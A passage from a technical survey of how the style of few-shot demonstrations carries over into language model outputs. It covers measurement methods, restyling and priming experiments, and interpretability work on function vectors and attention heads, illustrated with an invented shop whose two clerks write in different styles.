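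These measures also depend on what a program does. Bohr instructed the model to avoid defensive coding, and a program that doesn't check its input may behave differently when a file is damaged. Some of the drop in token count may therefore come from a change in function rather than style. An experimenter could run the programs on both sound and damaged files, and compare length only among programs that behave the same way. Counting tokens with and without docstrings would show how much of the difference comes from documentation.

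### Checking a measure before relying on it

The first precaution is to hold the outputs' content fixed. Wang and colleagues did this with their content summaries, and checked that the outputs stayed close in meaning to the original text. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, GPT-4o's outputs scored 0.76 without samples and 0.77 with them. But topic can still affect the classifier's score when the summary is fixed, as the zero-shot news articles show. An experimenter could test for this by pairing one journalist's summaries with another journalist's samples. If the classifier still attributes the outputs to the first journalist, it is probably responding to topic.

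The clerks' own replies can also be used to test a measure of style. A good measure should distinguish different clerks' answers to the same email, and should rate one clerk's replies about presents and about faults as similar. If it fails, masking the content may help. For some of their authorship tests, Zeng and Nini used POSNoise, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their grammatical categories and keeps function words and punctuation. "Toaster dead on arrival. Wants replacement." would become something like "NOUN ADJECTIVE on NOUN. VERB NOUN." This removes the toaster, but it also removes the choice of "dead" over "faulty", which is part of the style.

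The scored features should also include negative control outcomes, such as whether a reply offers a refund. Another candidate is proper noun overlap, which Blevins and colleagues used as a rough sign of shared topic.

Copying can inflate a style score. If a casual demonstration says "it'll be there Friday" and the model repeats this in every reply, the contraction count rises even if the rest of each reply is formal. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations of product reviewers contained hundreds of copied sentences. The experimenter can delete every run of, say, five or more words that also appears in the demonstrations, then rescore the outputs. Since stock phrases are part of some people's style, it makes sense to report both scores.

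Finally, the experimenter should choose the features before seeing the results. With 20 unrelated features and the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of one will look significant even if nothing has changed. Milička and colleagues ran 198 tests on their English texts and corrected for this by dividing the threshold by 198, to about 0.00025.

### Learning which feature changed

A list of style features fixed in advance can miss the one that changed most. The shop might count contractions and measure sentence length, while the casual demonstrations mainly make replies open with the customer's first name. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, propose a way to find such features from the outputs.

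Their method first turns each output into a vector Y, for example with StyleDistance. It then searches for a scoring function g, with values between 0 and 1, that makes the average difference between the two conditions as large as possible:

θ(g) = E[g(Y₁)] − E[g(Y₀)]

Y₁ is the output under the treatment and Y₀ the output without it. For the shop, these would be the replies after casual and formal demonstrations, respectively. Wibisono and Wang call the best function the maximally contrasting feature. If it could take any form, it would assign 1 to text that the treatment makes more common and 0 to text that it makes rarer. In practice, they train a neural network to approximate it. Their method can also adjust for background factors that influence which cases get the treatment, but an experimenter who assigns prompts at random doesn't need this.

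They tested the method on a collection of formal and informal sentences. They created an artificial treatment by drawing existing sentences in different proportions. In the control group, half the sentences were formal, and half contained a question mark or exclamation mark. The treatment raised one or both of these shares to 80 per cent. The table gives the average learned score for each kind of sentence, where "marks" means question or exclamation marks.

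| What the treatment changed | Informal, no marks | Informal, marks | Formal, no marks | Formal, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality and punctuation | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.204 | 0.940 |
| Punctuation only | 0.091 | 0.954 | 0.081 | 0.935 |
| Formality only | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

When only one feature changed, the learned score depended on that feature and not the other. In the first row, the treatment increased both features, but sentences with just one of them scored low because they became rarer. Formal sentences without marks, for instance, fell from 25 per cent of the total (0.5 × 0.5) to 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.2). Only sentences with both features became more common, rising from 25 to 64 per cent.

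This test was fairly easy because the treatment had a large effect and StyleDistance's training included both formality and punctuation. In a separate test, closer to a prompting experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote headlines in response to prompts that requested either a professional or a relaxed tone. The method learned one score for the prompts and another for the headlines, and both scores tracked formality for entertainment and for politics. However, the prompts contained instructions rather than demonstrations.

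Unlike a fixed list, the method can find changes that nobody thought to count, as well as combinations of features. But it doesn't name what it finds, so the experimenter has to read high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and decide what each group has in common. Correlated features are also hard to separate. If formal replies are also more polite, the score may increase with politeness even when the treatment directly changed only formality. If the vectors contain information about content, the learned feature can reflect content too. This could be a useful check, since running the method with an embedding of general meaning might reveal that one clerk's demonstrations lead to more refunds.

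The method looks for the largest difference, so it will usually find one in the outputs it learns from, even when the two conditions are equivalent. Wibisono and Wang describe it as exploratory and report scores on separate data. The shop could run it on a first batch of replies, write down the features it suggests, then count those features in a new batch.

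## Experiments that change only the style of the context

Several published experiments come close to comparing the shop's two invented clerks. Some keep the inputs of the demonstrations and rewrite the outputs in another style. Others use no demonstrations and test whether a model carries over the word order of one sentence, or the habits of the last speaker, into the text that follows.

### Rewritten summaries and stories

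Long and colleagues restyled demonstrations for four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, summarising chat dialogues from the SamSum dataset, continuing a story from its first sentence, and writing a story's last sentence. Each prompt had five demonstrations. ChatGPT rewrote their outputs in the active voice, the passive voice or a formal style, and people checked that the meaning stayed the same. The instruction was only to summarise the text or finish the story.

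The researchers then measured how many words the models' outputs shared with human-written references. They used ROUGE-L for summaries and, for stories, BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs. The table gives ChatGPT's scores.

| Task | No demonstrations | Original | Active | Passive | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 13.68 | 16.33 | 16.20 | 16.27 | 15.67 |
| SamSum summaries | 25.50 | 28.81 | 27.96 | 27.98 | 26.74 |
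| Stories | 4.92 | 7.73 | 7.68 | 7.35 | 6.93 |
| Story endings | 4.70 | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.08 | 6.64 |

With formal demonstrations, the SamSum score fell from 28.81 to 26.74, losing about 63 per cent of the gain from the original demonstrations. Long and colleagues infer that the model imitated the formal wording. The reference summaries aren't formal, so a more formal output would share fewer words with them. This evidence is indirect, as with any overlap score, because a vaguer or less accurate summary would also score lower.

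The active rewrites help show how much of the drop comes from style. Judging by the published examples, the original summaries were mostly active already, so these rewrites changed some words but hardly changed the style. For instance, "Logan has one more meeting at 2 pm" became "Logan will attend one more meeting at 2 pm". The active rewrites still lowered the SamSum score by 0.85 points, compared with 0.83 for passive rewrites and 2.07 for formal ones. So about 1.2 points of the formal drop seem to depend on formality, and the rest might occur with any rewriting by ChatGPT.

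ChatGPT's scores on all four tasks were lowest with formally rewritten demonstrations. This is consistent with the model imitating the demonstrations, since the formal rewrites also changed the vocabulary most. The pattern is less regular for other models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored 7.89 on stories with the original demonstrations and 8.61 with demonstrations rewritten in the active voice. The scores have no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise.

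The sample outputs are mixed. For a forum post about a drunken night out, ChatGPT's zero-shot summary begins "The author shares a humorous story". With the original casual demonstrations, the summary uses short verb phrases, such as "got drunk, went to their favorite bar". But with passive demonstrations, every clause of the SamSum sample is active, as in "Ivan invites Eric to his brother's wedding". The passive demonstration shown with it is only half passive, so it may have been too weak to change the model's style.

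Some rewrites changed more than style. The active version of one story demonstration also changes the format by merging four sentences into one, and Long and colleagues report that the number of sentences in the outputs then varied too. In another demonstration, someone missed out on a job "by being too useful" in their current one. The formal version gives the reason as "exceptional performance", which loses the irony. The original casual summary also appears at the end of that demonstration's forum post, apparently by mistake, so the model may have seen both versions.

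ChatGPT wrote both the active and the formal demonstrations from the same originals and with the same inputs, so comparing the two largely cancels the effect of ChatGPT's own style. The comparison still lacks a style score for the outputs, but anyone who has them could count passive clauses or rate formality.

### Worked solutions in fewer words

*LittleLearner* does report a property of the outputs themselves, their length. The study trained a five-billion-parameter model on text suited to American primary schools, then tuned it to chat. Each of its few-shot prompts contained three worked maths problems of the same type as the test problem.

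In one problem, Leo finds 27 stones, receives 11 more and gives 13 away. The prose solution explains each step in a sentence before calculating it. A solution in equations would contain only 27 + 11 = 38 and 38 − 13 = 25. A third version gives only the answer, 25.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy, primary school problems (per cent) | Accuracy, harder problems (per cent) | Reported output length (characters) |
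|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 6.0 | 352 |
| Prose | 36.8 | 5.9 | 374 |
| Equations | 17.0 | 1.6 | 99 |
| Answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 | 41 |

By these figures, average output length differs by 275 characters between prose and equations. However, the study gives the same three numbers (374, 99 and 41) as the average lengths of the demonstrations. Outputs are unlikely to match their demonstrations to the character in all three cases, so the table may list the demonstrations' lengths by mistake. The study's text also says that the model adjusted its output length to the examples, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

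Writing the examples as equations instead of prose halved the model's accuracy on primary school problems, although the calculations were the same. This drop is further evidence that the outputs changed. The model most likely copied the terse form and so wrote out less of the reasoning it needed to reach the right answer. But it might have had trouble connecting bare equations to word problems, in which case the cause was confusion rather than imitation.

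The study also tested written explanations of the method in place of worked examples. These explanations, roughly 60 to 130 words each, contained plenty of task information but changed neither the model's responses nor its accuracy. This makes it less likely that the worked examples had their effect simply by lengthening the prompt or describing the task.

The other two conditions provide less evidence about style. The researchers wrote the prose solutions to resemble the model's own answers, so the model had little new style to imitate. The answers-only demonstrations leave out the calculations, so they change content as well as style.

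Correctness is normally a good negative control outcome, but here it changed along with the style. A language model partly works out a problem by writing down the steps, so shortening the wording can also remove steps. In reasoning tasks, an experimenter may therefore be unable to change only the style of the output. Summarizing a complaint email is safer because the facts are already in the email.

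### Rewrites that also change the content

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) wanted to make base models answer more like assistants, as Lin and colleagues had done with the URIAL prompt. They selected 20 question-and-answer pairs that had worked well as demonstrations and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in several styles. They then used each pair as the only demonstration in a prompt for the base model Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o rated the outputs on six qualities, including depth, clarity and how engaging they were.

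Their measure, value impact, is the rating with a demonstration minus the rating without it, averaged over 50 test questions. This is a zero-shot contrast that measures quality instead of style, so subtracting the value impact of one version of the answers from that of another compares the two versions directly.

Hua and colleagues treat restyling as setting the style while averaging over the content, so the difference between two styles has the same form as the isolated effect defined earlier. The table gives the value impact of each version of the answers.

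| Version of the answers | Depth | Engaging | Clarity | Average of all six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Introduction, list and summary | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Longer | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Conversational | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| All three changes | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Conversational rewrites raised the rating for how engaging the answers were from −0.56 to 0.75. This rating is the closest the study comes to measuring style, since a judge would probably find a conversational answer more engaging. But GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the judging, and it may prefer text that resembles its own.

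The effects of the three changes interact. Separately, the three-part structure lowered the engaging rating by 1.07, extra length lowered it by 0.91, and a conversational tone raised it by 1.31. These effects sum to a loss of 0.67, but the three changes together raised the rating by 1.88. The effect of one style feature can therefore depend heavily on the others, and a result for conversational paragraphs may not hold for conversational lists.

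The content of the demonstrations also changed, since the longer versions contain more detail by design. Hua and colleagues also rewrote 20 answers to harmful or sensitive requests. These demonstrations raised the safety rating by 1.93 points in their original form, but by only 0.04 with the three-part structure. A change of layout alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so the rewritten answers probably refused less clearly or not at all.

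In the study's final tests, Llama 2's answers averaged 303 words with three demonstrations that had all three changes, and 225 words with three original ones. The two sets also contained different questions, so the difference in length may not be due to style alone.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) changed the theme of the demonstrations but kept the sentence pattern. They gave three base models a list of three metaphors and the start of a fourth, such as "nostalgia is". The usual list compares life to a journey, love to a battlefield and anger to a fire. The nature list compares them to a tide, a storm and a drought. In the published samples, the models completed the usual list with images such as time machines and warm blankets, and the nature list with mist, gardens and tides.

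By the definition used here, this changes the content, because calling nostalgia a garden means something different from calling it a time machine. A test with these two lists would mainly measure how much the model imitates subject matter, although a critic might count a writer's favourite images as part of that writer's style.

The sentence pattern is closer to style, and it stayed the same in the outputs for both lists. Both lists use that pattern, so comparing them can't show that it came from the examples. A comparison with zero-shot outputs is more informative, though it has the usual problems. Without examples, the models' metaphors took many forms, including "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother". With examples, most followed the pattern "nostalgia is a…".

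Fortier and colleagues also varied how familiar the metaphors were. With three familiar examples, 99 per cent of the model's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. With less conventional examples, which involved a library, a garden and a kettle, 29 per cent did. None of the images in the examples became common in the outputs, so the model wasn't simply copying them. It seems to have responded to how original the examples were. Originality isn't purely stylistic either, because an unusual comparison makes a different point from a familiar one. But the result shows that a model can follow an abstract property of its examples without repeating their words.

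### Word order without a task

"He gave the nurse his hand" and "He gave his hand to the nurse" describe the same event in almost the same words. People who have just read or heard one of these constructions are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else. Psychologists call this effect structural priming, the first sentence the prime, and the second the target. Priming works in people even when the prime contains nonsense words, as in "the waitress brunks the book to the monk", so it seems to depend little on meaning.

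The two primes in such a pair differ in style but not in content, and neither sets a task. Any priming a language model shows therefore can't come from information in the prime about what a good answer should contain.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured priming from the probabilities that a model gives to sentences:

priming effect = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

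T_X is a target sentence with structure X. P_X is a prime with the same structure, and P_Y is a prime with the same content as P_X but a different structure. A positive value means that the matching prime makes the target more probable than the other prime does.

For example, suppose the target "The guest threw the lady the pot" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". (These numbers are tiny because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities.) The priming effect is log(3/2), about 0.41 with natural logarithms.

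Both terms use the same target, so a model's general preference for one construction cancels out, but a difference between the primes does not. Suppose "cooked a worker a chicken" is so awkward that it lowers the log probability of any following sentence by 0.3. The measured effect would be 0.3 too low for targets like "threw the lady the pot" and 0.3 too high for targets like "threw the pot to the lady". Averaging the two effects removes this error, by the same logic as in the experiment where the two clerks swap styles.

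Sinclair and colleagues built about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets from templates. Besides the two ways to describe giving, they used active and passive sentences, such as "the actor followed the student" and "the student was followed by the actor". Each target appeared with ten different primes. In the main set, primes and targets also used different articles, so that a model couldn't score well just by repeating "a" or "the".

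The Transformer models they tested (the type of network behind current language models) showed structural priming. It was stronger when the prime and target were similar in meaning, when they were close together, and when the prompt contained more sentences with the same structure. The last result resembles a dose effect, although the extra sentences also made the prompt longer. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, later found that priming is also stronger when the prime and target share words and, as in people, when the prime contains rarer elements.

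If demonstrations work in the same way, the shop's curt summaries should have more influence on the summary of a new email about a kettle when the older emails are also about kettles. The last example should also matter more than the first, and unusual habits, such as leaving out articles, might carry over more strongly than common ones.

The method's main weakness is that the researchers supply the target and measure its probability instead of examining what the model writes. A 50 per cent rise in that probability, as in the example above, might change the outputs often or hardly ever, depending on what else the model could write at that point. The tests also cover only two choices of sentence structure, while real demonstrations differ in dozens of features at once.

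### Replies that match the previous speaker

Blevins and colleagues studied text that models wrote to continue conversations between people. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, ranging from one billion to 70 billion parameters. The dialogues came from collections of film scripts, radio interviews from the American broadcaster NPR, and everyday conversations written by learners of English. The model saw at least five turns and then wrote the rest of one speaker's part.

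They compared each reply with the turn just before it. The two baselines were a random utterance from another conversation in the same collection and the human reply that the model's reply had replaced. Sixteen models and three collections give 48 comparisons for each feature. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model matched the previous turn significantly more closely than the baseline did.

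| Feature | Closer than a random utterance | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Function words, average of nine classes | 44 of 48 | – |
| Function words, single classes | 18 to 42 of 48 | 5 to 27 of 48 |
| Reuse of words from the previous turn | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Reuse of proper nouns | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

Shared topic probably explains part of the first column. A random utterance from another conversation is usually about something else, as the result for proper nouns shows. Topic also affects function words, since a question about "your sister" tends to get a reply containing "she". Consistent with this, models beat the random baseline most often on personal pronouns (42 of 48) and least often on conjunctions (18 of 48), which should depend less on topic.

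The human reply is a better control for topic because it answers the same turn. The models still matched the previous turn more closely than people did in most comparisons of length and word reuse. This could happen without any imitation of style if models stay closer to the topic than people do, and the proper nouns suggest that some models do.

Instruction-tuned models repeated more proper nouns than base models but generally matched the previous turn less in other respects, especially in the Gemma family. This makes shared topic less convincing as the full explanation for the resemblance, because the features should then rise and fall together. Tuning seems to make models stay on topic more but adapt less to the conversation's style, which supports the view that a tuned model's default style persists. Tuned models were also often closer to human behaviour, since base models tended to match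 the previous turn more than people do. Larger models matched the previous turn slightly less than smaller ones, but this difference was not significant.

The study did not vary the style of the previous turn. A model that wrote short, chatty replies in every film dialogue would match many film characters without adapting to any of them. Random utterances from the same collection control for the general style of film dialogue, but not for the style of a particular film. The prompt also contained earlier turns by the character the model was playing, and the model may have been matching those. A follow-up experiment could rewrite the other speaker's turns, for example from casual to formal, and measure whether the model's replies change with them.

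### Which of these tests contain a source contrast

The studies differ in how close they come to a true source contrast.

| Study | What differed between conditions | What the researchers measured | Source contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Style of the demonstrations' outputs | Word overlap with references | In the prompts, but with no style score |
| *LittleLearner* | Wording of worked solutions | Accuracy and length | Yes for prose against equations, if the reported lengths are right |
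| Hua and colleagues | Style, and often the amount of detail | Ratings of quality | Partly |
| Fortier and colleagues | Theme or familiarity of metaphors | Images in the outputs | No, because the content changed |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Word order of the prime | Probability of a target sentence | Yes, but with primes instead of demonstrations |
| Blevins and colleagues | Nothing in the context; replies compared with baselines | Match with the previous turn | No |

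The priming experiments are the best evidence that the style of a context can influence a model that hasn't been asked to imitate it. They match the content almost perfectly, and a prime contains no task to learn. However, they show this only for sentence structure and the probabilities a model assigns, not for the overall style of the text it generates.

The other studies make it likely that models also imitate style in the text they write without being asked to. Long and colleagues controlled the prompts but used a poor measure, while Blevins and colleagues used better measures but made no controlled change in style. Imitation would explain both results. Shared topic can't explain the drop after formal rewriting, because the inputs stayed the same, and damage from ChatGPT's rewriting can't explain why models match the turns of unedited conversations.

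These experiments don't show how large the effect is on a property such as formality in an instruction-tuned model's prose, which is what the shop would want to know. *LittleLearner* comes closest to giving a size, but for a small research model and with doubtful length figures. The results for tuned models in conversation suggest that the effect would be smaller on a modern assistant than on a base model. An experimenter could measure it by combining the two designs, giving a tuned model active and formal versions of the same demonstrations and then counting features such as contractions and function words in its outputs.

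## What changes inside the model

Comparing outputs can show that the casual clerk's replies make a model write more casually, but not whether the model processes the style of those replies separately from the task they illustrate. If it does, a researcher might be able to disable one process without disrupting the other.

Researchers look for a separation between style and task information in the model's intermediate calculations. A Transformer processes a prompt in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Attention heads do part of this updating by collecting information from earlier tokens and adding it to the current token's list. Any information from the demonstrations that the model uses to write its answer must pass through attention heads, so they are a natural place to look.

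### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give an example with opposites. A clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "clean". A corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so its examples no longer show what the task is. The researcher takes the output of one attention head from clean prompts and inserts it into the run on the corrupted prompt. The head's effect is

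P(correct answer | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(correct answer | corrupted prompt)

If "dirty" becomes more probable, the head carries some information about the task. Patching can test one head at a time, whereas Ovcharov's masking cut off the last token's access to all the demonstrations at once.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to build a single vector that can stand in for a set of demonstrations. The procedure has four steps:

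1. Run the model on about 100 few-shot prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that Japan might go with Santiago. Patch each head's average into these prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Select the heads with the largest effects, often 20 of them, and add their averages together. The sum is the function vector.
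4. Add the vector to the model's internal state on a prompt with no demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers. If the model answers "Egypt" with "Cairo", the vector has conveyed the task.

Todd and colleagues found that these vectors also work in settings unlike the original prompts, including ordinary prose. The vectors often encode which outputs are possible, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct them. Demonstrations therefore seem to convey more than the set of possible outputs, even for these simple tasks.

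In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement.

A function vector made from the casual clerk's replies would not isolate their style, because the averages in step 1 reflect everything the replies have in common. Step 2 might also leave out the heads that matter most for style, since it selects heads that make the correct answer more probable. The shop could adapt the procedure by replacing the corrupted prompts with prompts that contain the formal clerk's replies to the same emails. It would then patch in each head's average from the casual prompts and measure how much more probable "it's" becomes relative to "it is", which would give a source contrast for each head.

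### How single demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how a function vector forms from individual demonstrations. They blocked the last token's attention to everything except one demonstration and the new input, and extracted a vector v₁ for that demonstration alone. After doing the same for the others, they used regression to approximate the full vector as a weighted sum:

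v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight corresponds to a position in the prompt rather than a particular example. With three, five or ten demonstrations, the weighted sum closely matched the real vector (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and average R² of at least 0.875). Adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. The main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

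The researchers then mixed clear and ambiguous examples. An example is ambiguous if it fits more than one task. For instance, "put" followed by "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In one past-tense experiment, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, so an equal split would have given them 30 per cent of the model's attention to the examples. They received 61 per cent in the intact model, but 32 per cent when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples. The model seems to identify informative examples best by comparing them with others in the prompt.

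In prompts without ambiguous examples, later demonstrations generally got more attention than earlier ones, although with ten demonstrations the intact model spread its attention more evenly. This is another reason to vary the order of the demonstrations.

If style works the same way, the influence of a mixed set of demonstrations should depend on how distinctive each one is, as well as on how many come from each clerk. Suppose a prompt contains two replies by the casual clerk that are full of contractions, and six by the formal clerk that are so plain that either clerk might have written them. If each casual reply scores 1 and each plain one scores 0, the weighted average is 0.25 when all eight replies get equal weight, and 0.5 when the model gives half its attention to the two casual ones. In a dose experiment, the shop should therefore score the style of each demonstration instead of only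 counting how many come from each clerk.

The sum also implies that clearly casual and clearly formal replies partly cancel each other. The Bayesian account predicts something similar, because evidence from separate demonstrations adds up in log odds. Finding this pattern therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues point out that the signals may also compete in later parts of the network, which could turn an intermediate vector into a choice of one style or the other.

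All of this is a prediction by analogy, because the experiments used simple tasks, such as turning one word into another, where the output has no style to measure.

### Format and task in the same heads

A function vector might represent a task in the abstract, such as "give the opposite", or a task tied to a particular kind of prompt. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations between words, including opposites, synonyms and plurals. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

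One ranking of each model's attention heads used activation patching to measure how much each head affects the answer. A second ranking measured how consistently each head represents the same relation across formats, by checking whether its outputs are more alike for two prompts about opposites than for a prompt about opposites and one about plurals.

The two rankings barely overlapped. In all four models, they shared none of their top five heads and between zero and four of their top 20. The heads that drove the answer also represented the same relation very differently when the format changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice versions of one relation were nearly orthogonal.

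Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also patched from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. Between one and four of the five strongest heads were still the usual function vector heads, and none of the five was among the top five format-independent heads. However, the largest effect of any single head ranged from 0.41 for patching French prompts into English ones to at most 0.02 for patching either kind of open-ended prompt into multiple choice.

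One example shows the difference between the two kinds of head most clearly. Opiełka and colleagues gave the same model three pairs of English opposites, two English words with French translations, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. They then added a vector for opposites, built either from the heads that drive the answer (a function vector) or from the format-independent heads (a concept vector). The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

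| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with the bracket. The function vectors therefore carried the language and format of the prompts they came from, as well as the task.

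As the last column shows, concept vectors can change an answer when the prompt already contains examples of the relation, but they had almost no effect in prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors start a task, while concept vectors can strengthen one that is already present.

Language and answer format aren't style as defined here, but like style, they concern the form of the answer. If demonstrations convey style the way they convey format, the attention heads that carry "give the problem and the remedy" may also carry "leave out the articles", in which case disabling those heads would remove both effects.

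In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a different separation, between what the input says and what the model should do with it. They patched outputs between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. Patching function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the meaning of the German word. Patching another set of heads, which copy whole words or names by meaning, changed the word but kept the output language. For the shop, the model might carry the details of the kettle complaint separately from the instructions implied by the demonstrations, but those instructions could still combine task and style.

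### Instructions and demonstrations

Written instructions may also engage different parts of the network than examples do. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended function vectors to written instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The corrupted prompts contained unrelated text or instructions for other tasks instead of shuffled demonstrations.

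The 20 strongest heads for instructions and the 20 strongest for demonstrations had only four heads in common in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. These counts were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions. Some of the difference between the two sets might come from the different kinds of corrupted prompt, although varying the unrelated text hardly changed which heads ranked highest for instructions.

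A vector built from demonstrations generally still worked fairly well with the attention heads identified using instructions, but a vector built from instructions usually did worse with the heads identified using demonstrations. Adding both vectors generally raised accuracy more than adding one. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information.

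These results fit Bohr's finding that instructions and examples together shortened code more than either did alone. They also suggest that requested and unrequested imitation could depend on partly different heads, since only requested imitation involves an instruction. The tasks that Davidson and colleagues used can't establish this, because they only tested whether the model got the right word.

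### In-context vectors

The nearest direct test on style uses a different kind of vector, the in-context vector, which Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou proposed in 2024. Researchers run a model on contrasting examples, such as toxic sentences and polite rewrites of them, and derive a direction from the differences in its internal state. They then add this direction at every layer while the model writes, with no demonstrations in the prompt. This method doesn't require finding particular attention heads.

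Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared in-context vectors with function vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. Function vectors did better on all four tasks with a precise answer: opposites, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. In-context vectors did better at removing toxic language and at turning negative text positive, a task on which function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction.

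In one study, even the strongest heads had little effect on the two broader tasks. This could mean that precise tasks depend on a few heads while style is spread across the network, and Brumley and colleagues, who ran the study, offer a similar explanation. But part of the difference between the precise and broader tasks came from where they added the vectors. When they moved the function vector from its usual place to the two middle layers, its performance on the broader tasks improved by up to 21 per cent. Scoring heads by the probability of one correct token may also suit naming a capital city better than rewriting a sentence, because a rewritten sentence can begin in many ways.

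Both of the broader tasks involve content as well as style. Sentiment is content, and making an insult polite may remove part of its meaning. In-context vectors were also unreliable. Vectors from different examples of the same task could have very different effects, and adding them too strongly made the text repetitive. The shop could run a cleaner test by contrasting the two clerks' replies to the same emails, with the facts matched as in a prompting experiment.

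### Two interventions and two outcomes

The claim that a model processes style and task separately would be much more convincing if researchers could disable each without the other. Suppose both clerks offer a replacement for broken goods and return the delivery fee for late ones, but the instruction doesn't mention this rule. A model can then learn the rule only from the demonstrations, and the shop can measure how often replies follow it separately from how often they use contractions. The table gives invented results that would show a clear separation.

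| What the experimenter disables | Source contrast (contractions per 100 words) | Replies that follow the rule (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 90 |
| Heads thought to carry style | 0.2 | 89 |
| Heads thought to carry the task | 1.9 | 52 |
| The same number of random heads | 2.0 | 90 |

The second row alone would not show that different heads serve style and the rule, because the same heads could serve both if style were easier to disrupt. Mild damage would then affect only the contractions. The third row rules out this explanation because it shows the reverse pattern.

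Feucht and colleagues found this pattern in copying. When they disabled the attention heads that copy text token by token, Llama 2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the heads that copy by meaning made the model worse at translation and synonyms but not at repeating nonsense. The results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

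Disabling the token-copying heads also caused what resembles a change of style. Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing. The models therefore seem to preserve exact wording partly through heads that aren't necessary for preserving meaning. An experimenter could disable these heads while the model processes a few-shot prompt to measure how much apparent imitation of style is literal copying. But the models in this study had to copy a text, and imitating a style in a new text may work differently.

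*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to give Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil. In each model, three attention heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six. In Qwen, disabling the main heads in that layer and then in two others sharply weakened the persona, while disabling random heads did not. The model's coherence and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable.

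The study calls these "style modulation heads", but an evil persona involves more than writing style. The study also used instructions to create the personas, and instructions may engage different heads than demonstrations do. MMLU tests general knowledge, which comes from training, so a stable score doesn't show that the model could still use task information from its prompt. The study doesn't include the reverse intervention, which would remove the task and leave the persona.

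Some evidence suggests that style and truthfulness overlap inside the model. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) selects one set of attention heads whose outputs best predict whether a text is in a target style, and another whose outputs best predict whether it is true. Some heads are in both sets. This doesn't show that the model uses them for both purposes, since a head can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

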